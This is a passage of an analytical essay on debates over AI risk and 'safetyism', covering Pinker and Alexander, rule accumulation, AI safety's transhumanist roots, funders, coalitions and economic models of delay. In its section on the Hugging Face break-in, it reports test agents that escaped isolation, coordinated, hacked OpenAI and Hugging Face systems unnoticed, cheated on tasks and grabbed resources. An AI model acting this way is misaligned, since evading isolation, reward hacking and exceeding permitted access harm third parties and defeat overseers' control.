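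According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's summary of a report in The Decoder, Pinker also conceded that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and hadn't expected AI companies to release products so recklessly. He disputes the prediction of extinction but takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously. He thinks doomsday stories do nothing to prevent these dangers, and that the remedy is careful safety engineering backed by independent oversight, accountability and human control.

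One of Pinker's arguments is that people who predict doom treat intelligence as a single quantity that can grow without limit. He thinks that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander answered that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, despite the philosophical difficulties, and that later models will be even more intelligent. He cited research in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variance in AI models' benchmark scores. He also mentioned a spoof paper which argues that no machine can be larger than a human being because size has many dimensions, although a cruise ship clearly is larger.

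Alexander also pointed out that Pinker's own doubts about AI have a track record. In 2022, critics noticed that GPT-3 failed at sums as simple as adding one trophy to two others. Pinker guessed that larger models would go on making such mistakes, but GPT-4 could do the sum. In 2023, he doubted that the technology would improve exponentially. Anyone who holds failed alarms against the safety community should judge its critics' failed reassurances by the same standard.

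Alexander has the stronger argument about whether AI will keep improving, but improvement is only one step towards extinction. As Pinker's remark about observation suggests, a very intelligent system might still need years of experiments before it could build a new weapon. It might also have no tendency to seek power. According to IT之家, Pinker thinks doomsday scenarios confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate. Safety advocates usually reply that a system could seek power because power is useful for whatever goal it has. We can't settle this disagreement with benchmark scores.

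Pinker returned to the subject at much greater length in November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), which begins with one of the two endings of *AI 2027*. In that ending, a superintelligent AI cures most diseases, ends poverty, and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people are in its way. Pinker notes that the scenario's authors had called 2027 the most likely year, which was then about six weeks away. Their median estimates were later, as he acknowledges, and the killing in the story happens in 2030, so it is too early to count *AI 2027* among the failed alarms.

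He also objects to Alexander's estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, which have ranged from one in five to one in three. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire, quotes him calling such figures "moods with decimal points". That is a fair criticism of anyone who treats them as measurements. But people still have to decide how much caution to take, and someone who calls extinction preposterous has in effect given it a probability close to zero.

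Robbins, writing in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, observes that Alexander and Pinker agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it without banning it. They differ over pace. According to IT之家, Alexander wants an international agreement to slow AI down, whereas the remedies it attributes to Pinker would apply at any speed. The third argument, at least as Pinker makes it, is therefore against slowing AI because of the risk of extinction, and it gives little support to a company that wants no safety rules.

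### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident two months before the exchange bears on both men's claims. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Singal writes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that they found ways to communicate, then broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. OpenAI did not notice any of this until Hugging Face told it.

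Yudkowsky, So8res (Nate Soares) and Sabien (2026) describe the break-in as part of a summer in which swarms of agents coordinated to cheat on their tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. Their post, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, marks a year since Yudkowsky and Soares published the book of that name. It adds that the public learned only in August how much worse things were than the first announcements had implied. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a Breakthrough Journal piece by two long-standing supporters of technological progress, gives a less dramatic explanation. It says that the agents had learned to cheat in training, where undetected cheating earned rewards. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing power in a poorly secured environment, with its usual safeguards switched off.

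The Breakthrough account may well be right about the mechanism, but it is not very reassuring, because safety researchers have long worried that training would reward behaviour nobody wanted and that a system would then repeat it somewhere more important. The account compares such tests to test flights that push a prototype aircraft to its limits. But test pilots normally fly where a crash will hurt nobody else, and this test damaged another company.

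The incident therefore counts against the idea that ordinary engineering will make AI safe without outside pressure. Engineers know how to isolate a computer and monitor what it does, but one of the richest AI companies failed to do either. But it is also the kind of harm Pinker says he takes seriously, and the independent oversight he recommends might have caught it.

The July attack is much weaker evidence about extinction. The agents broke into computers to cheat on a test, and no physical injuries have been reported. People discovered the attack within days and could repair the damage. To exterminate humanity, an AI would have to obtain weapons, overcome people trying hard to stop it, and either manage without human workers or persuade them to keep its power stations running. Robbins reports that Pinker regards this dependence on human industry as a kind of safeguard and that Alexander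 expects people to hand the power over, but the attack gives no evidence for or against either view.

Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% should probably raise it a little, because it is now harder to believe that AI systems will stay within their instructions or that companies will notice when they don't. Someone who thought extinction impossible for other reasons can still hold most of them. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport expects the near future to bring "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". In *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, Korman (2026) thinks the laboratories' fixation on the arrival of a godlike AI is making a mundane danger worse.

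Extinction is also a strange threshold for action. Breakthrough Journal mentions a 2025 study by RAND, a research organisation, which ruled out extinction through nuclear war because the world has too few usable warheads. Such a war could still kill hundreds of millions of people or more. Showing that AI is unlikely to kill everyone would likewise remove only one of many reasons for caution. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, cited the Hugging Face attack as one of his reasons for wanting to slow the improvement of AI.

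### Rules that pile up

The fourth argument is that caution can build up over decades until a country has far more of it than anybody would have chosen at the start. A legislature can add a rule after one frightening headline. Whoever wants to repeal it has to persuade people that nothing bad will follow, and will take the blame if something does. Companies that have paid to comply may also defend the rule, since it keeps out new competitors.

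American environmental review is a good example. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 is only a few pages long, but by the 2010s the average environmental impact statement under it was more than 600 pages long and took about four and a half years. Nobody planned this growth, which happened because courts asked for more analysis and agencies wrote longer documents to protect themselves from lawsuits. Nuclear regulation has lasted in much the same way. No president ordered the regulator to reconsider its use of the no-threshold model and ALARA until May 2025, about half a century after ALARA took shape.

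People who make this argument think that blocking projects also does wider damage. They argue that a society that stops building loses the skills to build, and has less wealth and knowledge to draw on when a pandemic or some other danger arrives. Hobart and Huber make an extreme version of this argument when they claim that excessive caution may be an existential risk. Some people who give great weight to the far future also worry about stagnation. The worry is more pressing with AI, because AI might help with nearly every other problem.

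Dean Ball, who favours light regulation, worries in his newsletter post *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* that once AI's catastrophic potential becomes obvious, panicking policymakers will demand much stricter rules than he thinks necessary. He also holds that markets and lawsuits often deal badly with unlikely catastrophes, so deliberate regulation is often necessary. If he is right on both counts, a good reply to the charge that AI safety holds back progress is that a few narrow rules made calmly now could prevent many bad ones later.

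Rules also don't always last forever. Congress abolished most economic regulation of airlines in 1978, and in 2023 it set page limits and deadlines for environmental reviews. Legislators can also give an AI law an expiry date, so that its supporters have to make the case for renewing it. This is a strong defence of audits, reporting duties and temporary limits.

The argument that AI differs from nuclear power because some mistakes can't be undone is much less convincing as a defense of a lasting worldwide ban, because the ban might itself be one of those mistakes. Robbins writes that Alexander sees a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours as the alternative if alignment research does not succeed. Governments could enforce such a ban only by monitoring the world's supply of powerful computers indefinitely, and the officials who ran that system would have strong reasons to keep it.

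## Does the AI safety community oppose technology in general?

The people who first warned about superintelligence were unusually enthusiastic about other technologies, and one of the best known initially wanted superintelligence too.

### Transhumanist beginnings

Transhumanists hope to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, including ageing and death. In 1988 the philosopher Max More helped start *Extropy*, a magazine for a particularly optimistic branch of the movement. Its readers, the Extropians, looked forward to much longer lives and to settling space, and distrusted any government that might interfere. In 2004 More proposed replacing the precautionary principle with a "proactionary principle", under which anyone who wanted to restrict a technology would have to justify doing so.

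Two members of the Extropians' mailing list, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, later did more than almost anyone to found AI safety. Yudkowsky began as what people would now call an accelerationist. *Staring into the Singularity*, which he wrote as a teenager in 1996, called for people to create smarter-than-human intelligence as soon as they could. Four years later he founded the Singularity Institute to help build it. He gradually concluded that such a machine would be extremely dangerous unless someone first worked out how to give it the right goals. The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), campaigns to stop the development of smarter-than-human AI.

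Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. In 2005 he published a fable that represents ageing as a dragon that eats thousands of people every day, while respectable citizens explain why this is natural and even good for them. When the king finally has the dragon killed, he grieves for everyone who died because he started so late. Bostrom made the same complaint about needless delay that critics now make against AI safety, nine years before his book *Superintelligence* made AI risk widely known.

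A year after the fable, Bostrom and Toby Ord, who later wrote a well-known book on existential risk, published a test for people who object to human enhancement. Someone who thinks it would be bad to make people more intelligent has to say whether it would be good to make them less intelligent. If they think that would be bad too, they owe an explanation of why the present level is the best one.

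This history is better evidence about the founders than about people who joined later. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes John Sherman, a television producer from Baltimore who knew nothing about AI until he came across a 2023 article by Yudkowsky, and who now runs a group that warns the public about extinction. Recruits like him may not share the founders' hopes of living for centuries. But the founders haven't turned against technology. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, want governments to halt advanced AI, and would like scientists to work on making humans more intelligent instead.

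### Mosquitoes, vaccines and baby formula

Nobody seems to have published a survey of AI safety researchers' views on nuclear power, genetically modified crops and life extension, which would be better evidence than anyone's biography. The regular surveys of effective altruists mostly cover which causes people would support. The 2024 survey of 17 AI safety experts that Transformer discusses was about the movement's mistakes (the most common complaints were that it was too theoretical and too insular). The closest available evidence may be a 2016 survey of readers of LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, in which a large majority said they would consider having a child genetically modified. However, the respondents were volunteers, and many had nothing to do with AI.

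The actions of people in and around the community are more informative. In 2020 effective altruists helped to run and fund 1Day Sooner, which campaigned for human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. It signed up more than 30,000 people who were willing to be infected with the coronavirus. This counts against the charge of safetyism as well as the charge of disliking technology, because the volunteers offered to take a small risk of death so that a vaccine might arrive sooner.

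In 2017 Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety, gave $17.5 million to Target Malaria, which is developing gene drives that it hopes will shrink populations of the mosquitoes that carry malaria. A gene drive is a genetic change that spreads through a wild population because nearly all the offspring inherit it. Many environmental groups want a moratorium on gene drives. A funder that opposed genetic modification on principle would probably not support a modification designed to spread in the wild.

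One of the main examples in Yudkowsky's 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria* is an intravenous formula that damaged the livers of sick American infants. Doctors in Europe had a safer formula, but American regulators had not approved it. Yudkowsky was as angry about this as any critic of slow drug approval.

These examples come from a few prominent people and one large funder, and an effective altruist who works on malaria may have no interest in AI. Most AI safety organisations have no official position on crops or reactors, but it is hard to find one that campaigns against either.

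### Paying for progress

Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), it directed more than $1 billion across all its causes in 2025. Its grants for technical AI safety research, not counting its other spending on AI, rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

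The same organisation also funds work to speed up technology. In March 2025 it launched a fund that will spend at least $120 million over three years on economic growth and scientific progress, with $60 million coming from Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving's *Announcing Our New $120M Abundance & Growth Fund* (2025) gives reasons that a critic of AI safety might also give. It argues that the growth of regulation, even when well-intentioned, has raised costs and slowed progress, that environmental reviews delay green energy, and that public research agencies prefer safe, incremental projects to risky ones that might transform a field. The fund's interests, as now listed by Coefficient Giving, include cheaper energy and the reform of clinical trials. The organisation also gave early support to Roots of Progress, whose readers later argued about the word "safetyism".

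The funder probably didn't set up the fund to improve its reputation after people called it safetyist, because it was already making similar grants. It had given almost $27 million since 2015 to groups that want cities to allow more housing, and over $20 million since 2021 to groups trying to accelerate science and innovation. The housing grants began eight years before anyone applied the term "safetyism" to AI.

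The new fund's minimum budget works out at $40 million a year, about a quarter of what the organisation spent on technical AI safety in 2025. An organisation that disliked technology would be unlikely to spend that much on it.

The people who worry about AI may not be the ones who wanted to fund the growth grants. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, used to run the organisation's work on global health. He writes in his letter that he was at first sceptical that work on AI risk was as important or as tractable as his colleagues thought. The growth grants might therefore show only that the organisation employs people who disagree with each other.

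There is some overlap, however. Tom Davidson, who worked on AI strategy at Coefficient until last year, and Matt Clancy, the growth fund's first leader, have both calculated that research and development brings society very large returns. Coefficient has since hired Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the pro-innovation Institute for Progress, to oversee both its work on American AI policy and the growth fund, which is strong evidence that it does not want to stop technology.

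The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, devotes a chapter of *What We Owe the Future* (2022) to the dangers of technological stagnation. He says new ideas get harder to find as the easy discoveries run out, and the world has so far compensated by employing more researchers. It may not be able to keep doing so once populations shrink. If progress then stopped, people might be stuck for centuries with the ability to engineer a deadly virus but without good defences against one.

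A small yearly risk adds up over a long period of stagnation. If the chance of a catastrophe were 1 in 1,000 each year, the chance of getting through 1,000 years without one would be about 37% (0.999^1,000). MacAskill worries about AI too, but he thinks it could end stagnation by automating research. Anyone who accepts his argument has a reason to want any pause in AI to be temporary.

### AI builders who want to slow down

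Some of the people asking for a slower pace build AI for a living. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Anthropic's Dario Amodei published in September 2026, calls for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the companies to coordinate their pace, and for governments to cooperate. Two years earlier, Amodei had predicted that AI could fit fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five or ten. It is hard to call him an opponent of technology, though a critic like Andreessen would say that the head of a leading company has commercial reasons to want the race to slow down.

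That explanation works less well for employees who leave. Zvi quotes Robert O'Callahan, who resigned from Google because his team was designing chips to make AI much faster and cheaper and he thought AI was "already progressing too fast". O'Callahan said he had enjoyed the work and loved his colleagues, and he had nothing obvious to gain by resigning, though one resignation can't show what most engineers think.

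Michael Nielsen is a physicist who worked on AI in the early 2010s and wrote a popular online textbook about neural networks. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024), he describes how he came to doubt the wisdom of that work. He considered becoming an anti-AI activist and even taking the textbook offline, but did neither because both seemed to him hasty reactions to a problem he didn't yet understand. His doubts also spread beyond AI, until any contribution to science and technology seemed questionable to him.

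### When the fear spreads beyond AI

Nielsen's argument depends on the possibility of a "recipe for ruin", his term for a set of instructions simple and cheap enough that a small group with ordinary education and resources could follow it to do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today, but before physicists understood the atom, nobody could have guessed that bringing two inert lumps of metal together would destroy a city. Nielsen thinks further discoveries will probably lead to such a recipe eventually, and that superintelligent AI would make this happen sooner, even if it did exactly what its users told it to.

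Bostrom had made a similar argument in his 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis". He compared inventing things to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back, and suggested that one ball might destroy any civilisation that drew it. He discussed constant surveillance of everyone on Earth as one precaution, though he did not simply recommend it.

This argument gives critics who call AI safety anti-technology something real to object to. If a recipe for ruin could come out of chemistry or biology, the case for caution applies to much research that has nothing to do with AI, and scientists can't always tell beforehand which research that is. The argument is also hard to test. Nielsen says physicists and chemists tend to find such recipes plausible while many economists don't, and admits that a profession's intuition is no substitute for a detailed argument. But people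 who fear such recipes are understandably reluctant to publish that kind of detail.

Nielsen doesn't conclude that science should stop. He says he would probably leave the wider problem to later generations if superintelligence were not approaching, because people have so far coped surprisingly well with the dangers they create.

The community has supported limits on a few kinds of biological research. The clearest example is mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary life. In December 2024, a group of 38 scientists warned in *Science* that people, animals and plants might have little immunity to them. The group said nobody should create such bacteria without compelling evidence that it would be safe, which is precaution in the strong Wingspread sense. It did not object to making individual mirror-image molecules, which could be useful as drugs, and some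 of its members had once hoped to make mirror cells themselves.

Coefficient Giving says its biosecurity team has worked to reduce the risk from mirror bacteria. The team's wider plan against engineered pandemics has four parts: better respirators, buildings that keep germs out, systems to detect unknown pathogens, and faster vaccines and treatments. The team fears a few technologies, but all four parts of its plan would require people to invent or build others.

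### New allies

Since 2025 AI safety groups have been forming alliances with people who are much less fond of technology. In January 2026 about 90 people, including trade unionists, clergy, progressive organisers and supporters of President Trump, met at a New Orleans hotel to discuss AI. The Future of Life Institute, Tegmark's organisation, deliberately excluded the industry, although it had invited technology executives to its 2017 conference at Asilomar, California. Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears*, which relays reporting by The Verge, says the organisers thought companies had dominated earlier discussions.

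The outcome was *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The safety groups PauseAI and ControlAI endorsed it, as did the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders. All 33 principles concern AI. Hardin (2026) explains in the institute's press release, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, that the principles include a ban on legal personhood for AI, labels that tell people when they are dealing with a bot, and criminal liability for executives responsible for certain serious harms.

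The organisers were careful to say that they wanted the benefits of AI. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* quotes Tegmark as saying AI has "incredible opportunities to help humanity flourish like never before". Ekō, which campaigns against corporate power, tells supporters on its page about the declaration (2026) that it understands why many people call themselves "anti-AI", but that controllable AI tools offer a better path.

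Some partners object to more than AI. In the same press release, Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, accuses Silicon Valley and the federal government of "a transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families". The Future of Life Institute chose to include this remark in its announcement. Yudkowsky and Bostrom came to AI safety through transhumanism. Yudkowsky would like more research on enhancing human intelligence, which a person who sees transhumanism as the enemy may well want to stop along with AI.

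Opponents of data centres have mostly come to AI through concerns other than AI safety. In June 2026 more than 500 organisations asked Congress to halt the approval and construction of new data centres, citing mainly energy, water and pollution. None of the signatories named in Common Dreams' *Alarmed by 'Rapid, Largely Unregulated Rise' of AI Data Centers* (2026) is an AI safety group. Food & Water Watch, which organised the letter, also campaigns to ban fracking. By November two of its staff were asking for brakes on advanced AI itself. *It's Time to Slam the Brakes on Advanced AI* (Schlosberg and Jones, 2026) describes the technology as a threat to the economy, democracy and the planet.

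Senator Bernie Sanders has tried to bring the two groups together. He met Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI's offices in February, and in March he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to ban the construction of data centres until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* doubts that the coalition will hold. Some people who dislike AI dismiss talk of extinction as industry advertising, while some safety advocates think local campaigners greatly exaggerate data centres' water use, a view the writer shares.

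The community disagrees about whether to make these alliances. Sherman told Transformer that his main concern is extinction but that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". Leicht is more sceptical, and fears that a movement which takes up everyone's complaints will end up with popular but poor policies, such as data centre moratoriums, lose sight of extinction, and lose the respect that experts have earned.

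Sherman's motive is tactical, and a tactical alliance is weak evidence that he or anyone else dislikes technology. Such an alliance could still do harm. If a safety group helps block a data centre by repeating a claim about water that it doesn't believe, it misleads the residents and deprives them of a building they might have wanted.

### Protests and an attack

Public protests by people who want AI stopped are small. In March 2026 campaigners marched on Anthropic's office in San Francisco in what Understanding AI calls the largest AI safety protest in American history. Transformer puts the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred. One sign read "MAY YOUR GPUs CHIP AND SHATTER", which sounds like the original Luddites. The demand Transformer reports was much milder, asking company heads to commit to a pause if everyone else paused too.

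On 10 April somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters. He had written online about the risk of extinction from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server over about two years. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Transformer found that people in AI safety quickly condemned the violence, and that those celebrating it online were mostly from outside the community. One man's alleged crime doesn't show what thousands of researchers and campaigners think about technology.

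### The opposite accusation

In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), Émile Torres and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who used to co-lead Google's AI ethics team, develop Torres's complaint that safety advocates love technology too much. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, money and a vision of a technological utopia, and descend from the eugenics of the early twentieth century. They say this vision explains why companies are racing to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do nearly any intellectual task. They would prefer engineers to build systems for specific tasks, because they think nobody can properly test a machine that is supposed to do everything.

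They are right about much of the history connecting AI safety to the AI companies. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* helped inspire OpenAI, and safety advocates find this uncomfortable too. Transformer quotes Daniel Filan, a researcher at the testing organisation METR, who says that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might suspect that something had gone wrong.

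The argument is weaker as an account of what people want now. Someone can inherit the eugenicists' interest in human enhancement without their wish to decide who may have children. The label also covers both Yudkowsky, who wants a treaty to halt AI development, and investors who want no limits on it, so it isn't much help in predicting what a person will do about AI.

The accusations that the community is hostile to technology and that it is too devoted to technology contradict each other if both describe one person's attitude to technology as a whole. The history and the grants favour the second accusation, which Gebru and Torres make. But devotion to technology in the long run can be a person's reason for holding back one technology now. If she expects technology to end disease and let humanity settle the galaxy, she believes that humanity has an enormous amount to lose by dying out first,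 and that belief can make her more cautious about AI than somebody who expects nothing special from the future.

The accusations can also be true of different people. Toscano and Yudkowsky both want AI companies restrained, but Toscano wants this in order to prevent the transhumanist future.

### Is "technology" something to be for or against?

Some advocates of a pause reply that the question is badly framed. A glucose monitor that keeps a diabetic alive and a virus that wrecks other people's computers are both technology, so we learn almost nothing about whether something is good from knowing that it is technology. People who say that technology has always turned out well tend to leave out chemical weapons, which most governments have banned without making the world any poorer. On this view, a forecast about AI should start from what AI systems do, and it matters little that they belong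 to the same category as ploughs and printing presses.

An optimist can answer that the long record of false alarms still supports the rule of thumb that new technology usually does more good than harm. Someone who puts AI in a narrower category, such as "weapons" or "alien minds", before anybody has built a superintelligence is already assuming much of what she needs to prove.

Useful technologies are also harder to separate from dangerous ones than the glucose monitor example suggests. Nielsen quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". An AI that designs vaccines well may be able to design viruses too. So a person who objects only to dangerous technology may end up restricting much useful technology as well.

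The rule of thumb is also only about what usually happens. Someone can agree that AI will probably be the best technology ever invented, put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, and still think that 10% is far too high because the catastrophe would be irreversible.

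## Why would someone who accepts risk want to slow AI down?

A venture capitalist who invests $1 million in a company can lose at most that. If the company fails, as most of hers will, she can back another next year. If safety advocates like such bets as much as Toner thinks, it may seem odd that a 5% or 10% chance of disaster from AI bothers them.

Someone who accepts risk may still have reason to refuse a bet with a positive expected profit if losing it would stop them from making others. Suppose an investor expects to make 20 more investments in her career, each with an expected profit of $1 million. Somebody offers her an extra deal with an expected profit of $1.5 million, but with a 10% chance of a scandal that would end her career. The scandal would cost her $20 million in expected future profits, so a 10% chance of it costs her $2 million on average, which is $500,000 more than she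 expects to make from the deal. She should turn it down even if she is risk-neutral. If she had only ten investments left, the same chance of scandal would cost her $1 million on average, and she should accept.

The investor doesn't give ruin any special weight. She counts it against the deal only because she would miss later profits, so her answer depends on how large those profits would be.

An AI that permanently took control from humanity would leave people unable to make later bets. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, expect such a takeover to be irreversible because AI's abilities would keep growing much faster than people's. They conclude that there is "no room for trial and error". They also calculate that a planner acting for all humanity would pay a great deal to reduce the risk, and might prefer not to build such an AI if some risk remained.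 But their main calculation assumes that the planner is risk-averse, so it doesn't rebut the suspicion that AI safety is just risk aversion. Two older arguments do, because they also apply to someone who is risk-neutral.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) begins with what looks like a case for developing technology as fast as possible. He puts the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, at about ten trillion. If ten billion people could live around an average star, then every second of delay in settling the region prevents more than ten trillion possible lives. By that measure, someone who brought the necessary technology forward by one second would do more good than almost any charity could.

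Bostrom then compares the loss from delay with the loss from extinction. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people could realistically delay technology by years or decades. Suppose the future would last one billion years and be equally valuable throughout. A year's delay then loses one billionth of its value. A one-percentage-point chance of extinction loses 1% of its value in expectation, the same as a delay of 10 million years. The figure is higher for a longer future, and Bostrom puts it at over 10 million years. Under the billion-year assumption, a ten-year pause in AI would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than a millionth of a percentage point.

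The conclusion depends on some strong premises. People in the distant future have to count as much as people alive now, and their lives have to be worth living. Value has to add up, so that a trillion happy lives are worth a trillion times as much as one. Extinction must also be permanent, with nothing of comparable value taking humanity's place. This is less obvious for AI than for an asteroid, since Bostrom defines an existential catastrophe as one that destroys or cripples "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include machines. If an AI killed everyone and then filled the galaxy with happy minds of its own, that might not count as an existential catastrophe under this definition. Most people would be appalled by that outcome, but they would need a reason other than total happiness to object to it.

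Bostrom says the premises can be weaker than this. For example, it is enough if a large part of what matters can be added up, not necessarily all of it. He thinks the argument still holds with some discounting of the future, but it fails with much of the kind economists normally use. At a constant discount rate of 1% a year, the whole future is worth only about as much as a hundred years at today's value, and cutting risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of about a year. He also admits that someone who cares only about people already alive has a reason to want speed, because those people will otherwise die of old age.

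The argument implies that a utilitarian should reduce existential risk, and slowing AI is only one possible way to do that. If a slowdown increased the risk by a millionth of a percentage point, perhaps by putting a more careless developer in the lead, the argument would count against it as strongly as it would favor one that reduced the risk by the same amount. Because so much of the future is at stake, even a tiny change in risk outweighs every other consideration, and many people distrust the argument for that reason.

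### The value of finding out first

The second argument applies even without galaxies at stake. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers whether to develop wilderness when nobody yet knows how much people will value it later. If the developers wait, they can still build next year, but if they build now, they can't restore the wilderness if they later learn it was worth more. Waiting keeps a choice open, which is valuable even to someone who isn't risk-averse, and a simple comparison of expected benefits leaves that value out. Economists call it quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

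Suppose a company could release a new AI system today, with a 95% chance of bringing society a gain of 100 units and a 5% chance of causing an irreversible loss of 1,000. The expected value of releasing it now is 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45. Never releasing it has a value of 0, so a risk-neutral person who had to choose between now and never would choose now.

But suppose she can also wait a year while researchers test the system, and the delay lowers the expected value by 5. If the tests would always reveal a bad case, she will release the system only when it is good, and waiting is worth 0.95 × 100 − 5 = 90. If the tests would reveal nothing, she will release it next year anyway, and waiting is worth 45 − 5 = 40. If they would catch a share q of the bad cases, they remove that share of the expected loss of 50, so waiting is worth 40 + 50q. This is more than 45 whenever q is above 0.1,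 so she should wait if the tests would catch more than one bad case in ten.

The 50q in this formula is the quasi-option value. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that analysts miss it when they replace every uncertain quantity with its average. An analyst who did that here would compare 45 with 40 and release the system at once, because she overlooked the chance to change her mind.

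Greater variance makes waiting more attractive, though one might expect a person who likes high-variance bets to be less patient. If the possible loss is 2,000 instead of 1,000 and the gain rises to about 153, releasing the system now is still worth 45. But a year of perfect testing is now worth 140 instead of 90, because it lets her keep the larger gain and avoid the larger loss. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, proves this point in general. It also shows that uncertainty makes a small trial more valuable if the trial's possible losses are limited. A risk-neutral person may therefore prefer a limited release to either a full release or a pause.

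The example assumes the tests never raise a false alarm, which favors waiting. If the tests catch half the bad cases but also keep some good systems off the market forever, waiting stops being worthwhile once they block about a fifth of the good systems.

The loss from waiting could also be much higher than 5 once it includes the deaths from delay, which are as irreversible as anything the system might do. If that loss were more than 50, no test could be good enough to justify waiting. In a passage that Fisher and Hanemann quote, Arrow and Fisher say that an action's irreversibility reduces its benefits, which people should then weigh against the costs as usual. They add that an irreversible action isn't necessarily one that "should not be undertaken".

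### Forty years to adopt a new technology

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) applied this kind of reasoning to AI. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. If that happens, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. A risk-neutral planner decides when each sector should adopt the new technology.

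In their numerical example, the planner initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a disaster lies ahead. If there is one, it will take 20 years on average to appear. Each year without a disaster lowers her estimate, to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40. So she first allows the technology in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, then in more dangerous ones as her estimate falls.

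Her optimal pace is very slow. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, she takes about 40 years to introduce the new one everywhere. If the new one improves by 3.8%, she takes almost 60.

Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons for their surprising conclusion that a better technology should spread more slowly. A more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. Faster growth also makes the distant future a larger share of what the planner in their model values, so a few years' delay matters relatively little and permanent damage matters more. The second reason resembles Bostrom's argument, but their planner discounts the future at 4% a year, and the model doesn't involve settling other galaxies.

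The result assumes that half the sectors that have adopted the technology can't go back after a disaster, and that the damage in each is one to five times what the sector produces. If the damage is smaller than the benefits, a faster-growing technology should spread faster. The most important assumption is that the planner learns simply because time passes, so society would discover a harmful use just as soon if nobody had adopted the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman advise caution in interpreting their conclusions, and the 40 years are an illustration of how the model works, not a forecast or a recommendation.

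Another limit is that the paper is about how fast people should start using AI, so it gives no direct support to campaigners who want companies to stop training more powerful models. In the paper's model, the new technology keeps improving at the same rate however few sectors use it, and improving it is perfectly safe. The campaigners may think a more powerful model is dangerous before anybody outside the company has used it.

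The model does help explain why a risk-neutral person might want the government to slow companies down. In the model, private firms adopt the new technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. The same can happen in the AI example. Suppose the company receives the whole gain of 100 but bears only 100 of the loss of 1,000. It then expects 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 100 = 90 from releasing the system now. If it gave up 5 to wait, it could expect no more than 90, even with perfect tests. The company would therefore have no reason to wait, even if it had the same attitude to risk as a member of the public and they agreed on all the probabilities.

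### Does delay teach anything?

So the dispute is largely about q, the share of bad cases that people would discover by waiting. It is easy to build a model in which delay is useful by assuming that it is. For example, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two risk-neutral countries racing to build advanced AI, and assumes that safety improves with time.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replied to an earlier version of Acemoglu and Lensman's paper by changing its assumption about how people learn. If they can discover harms only by using AI, slow adoption means slow learning, and the prospect of learning generally favours faster adoption. But if adoption can't be reversed, a planner who thinks AI worthwhile on balance should still adopt it more gradually than she would if she expected to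 learn nothing. One who thinks AI harmful on balance may want to try a little of it, in case she is wrong.

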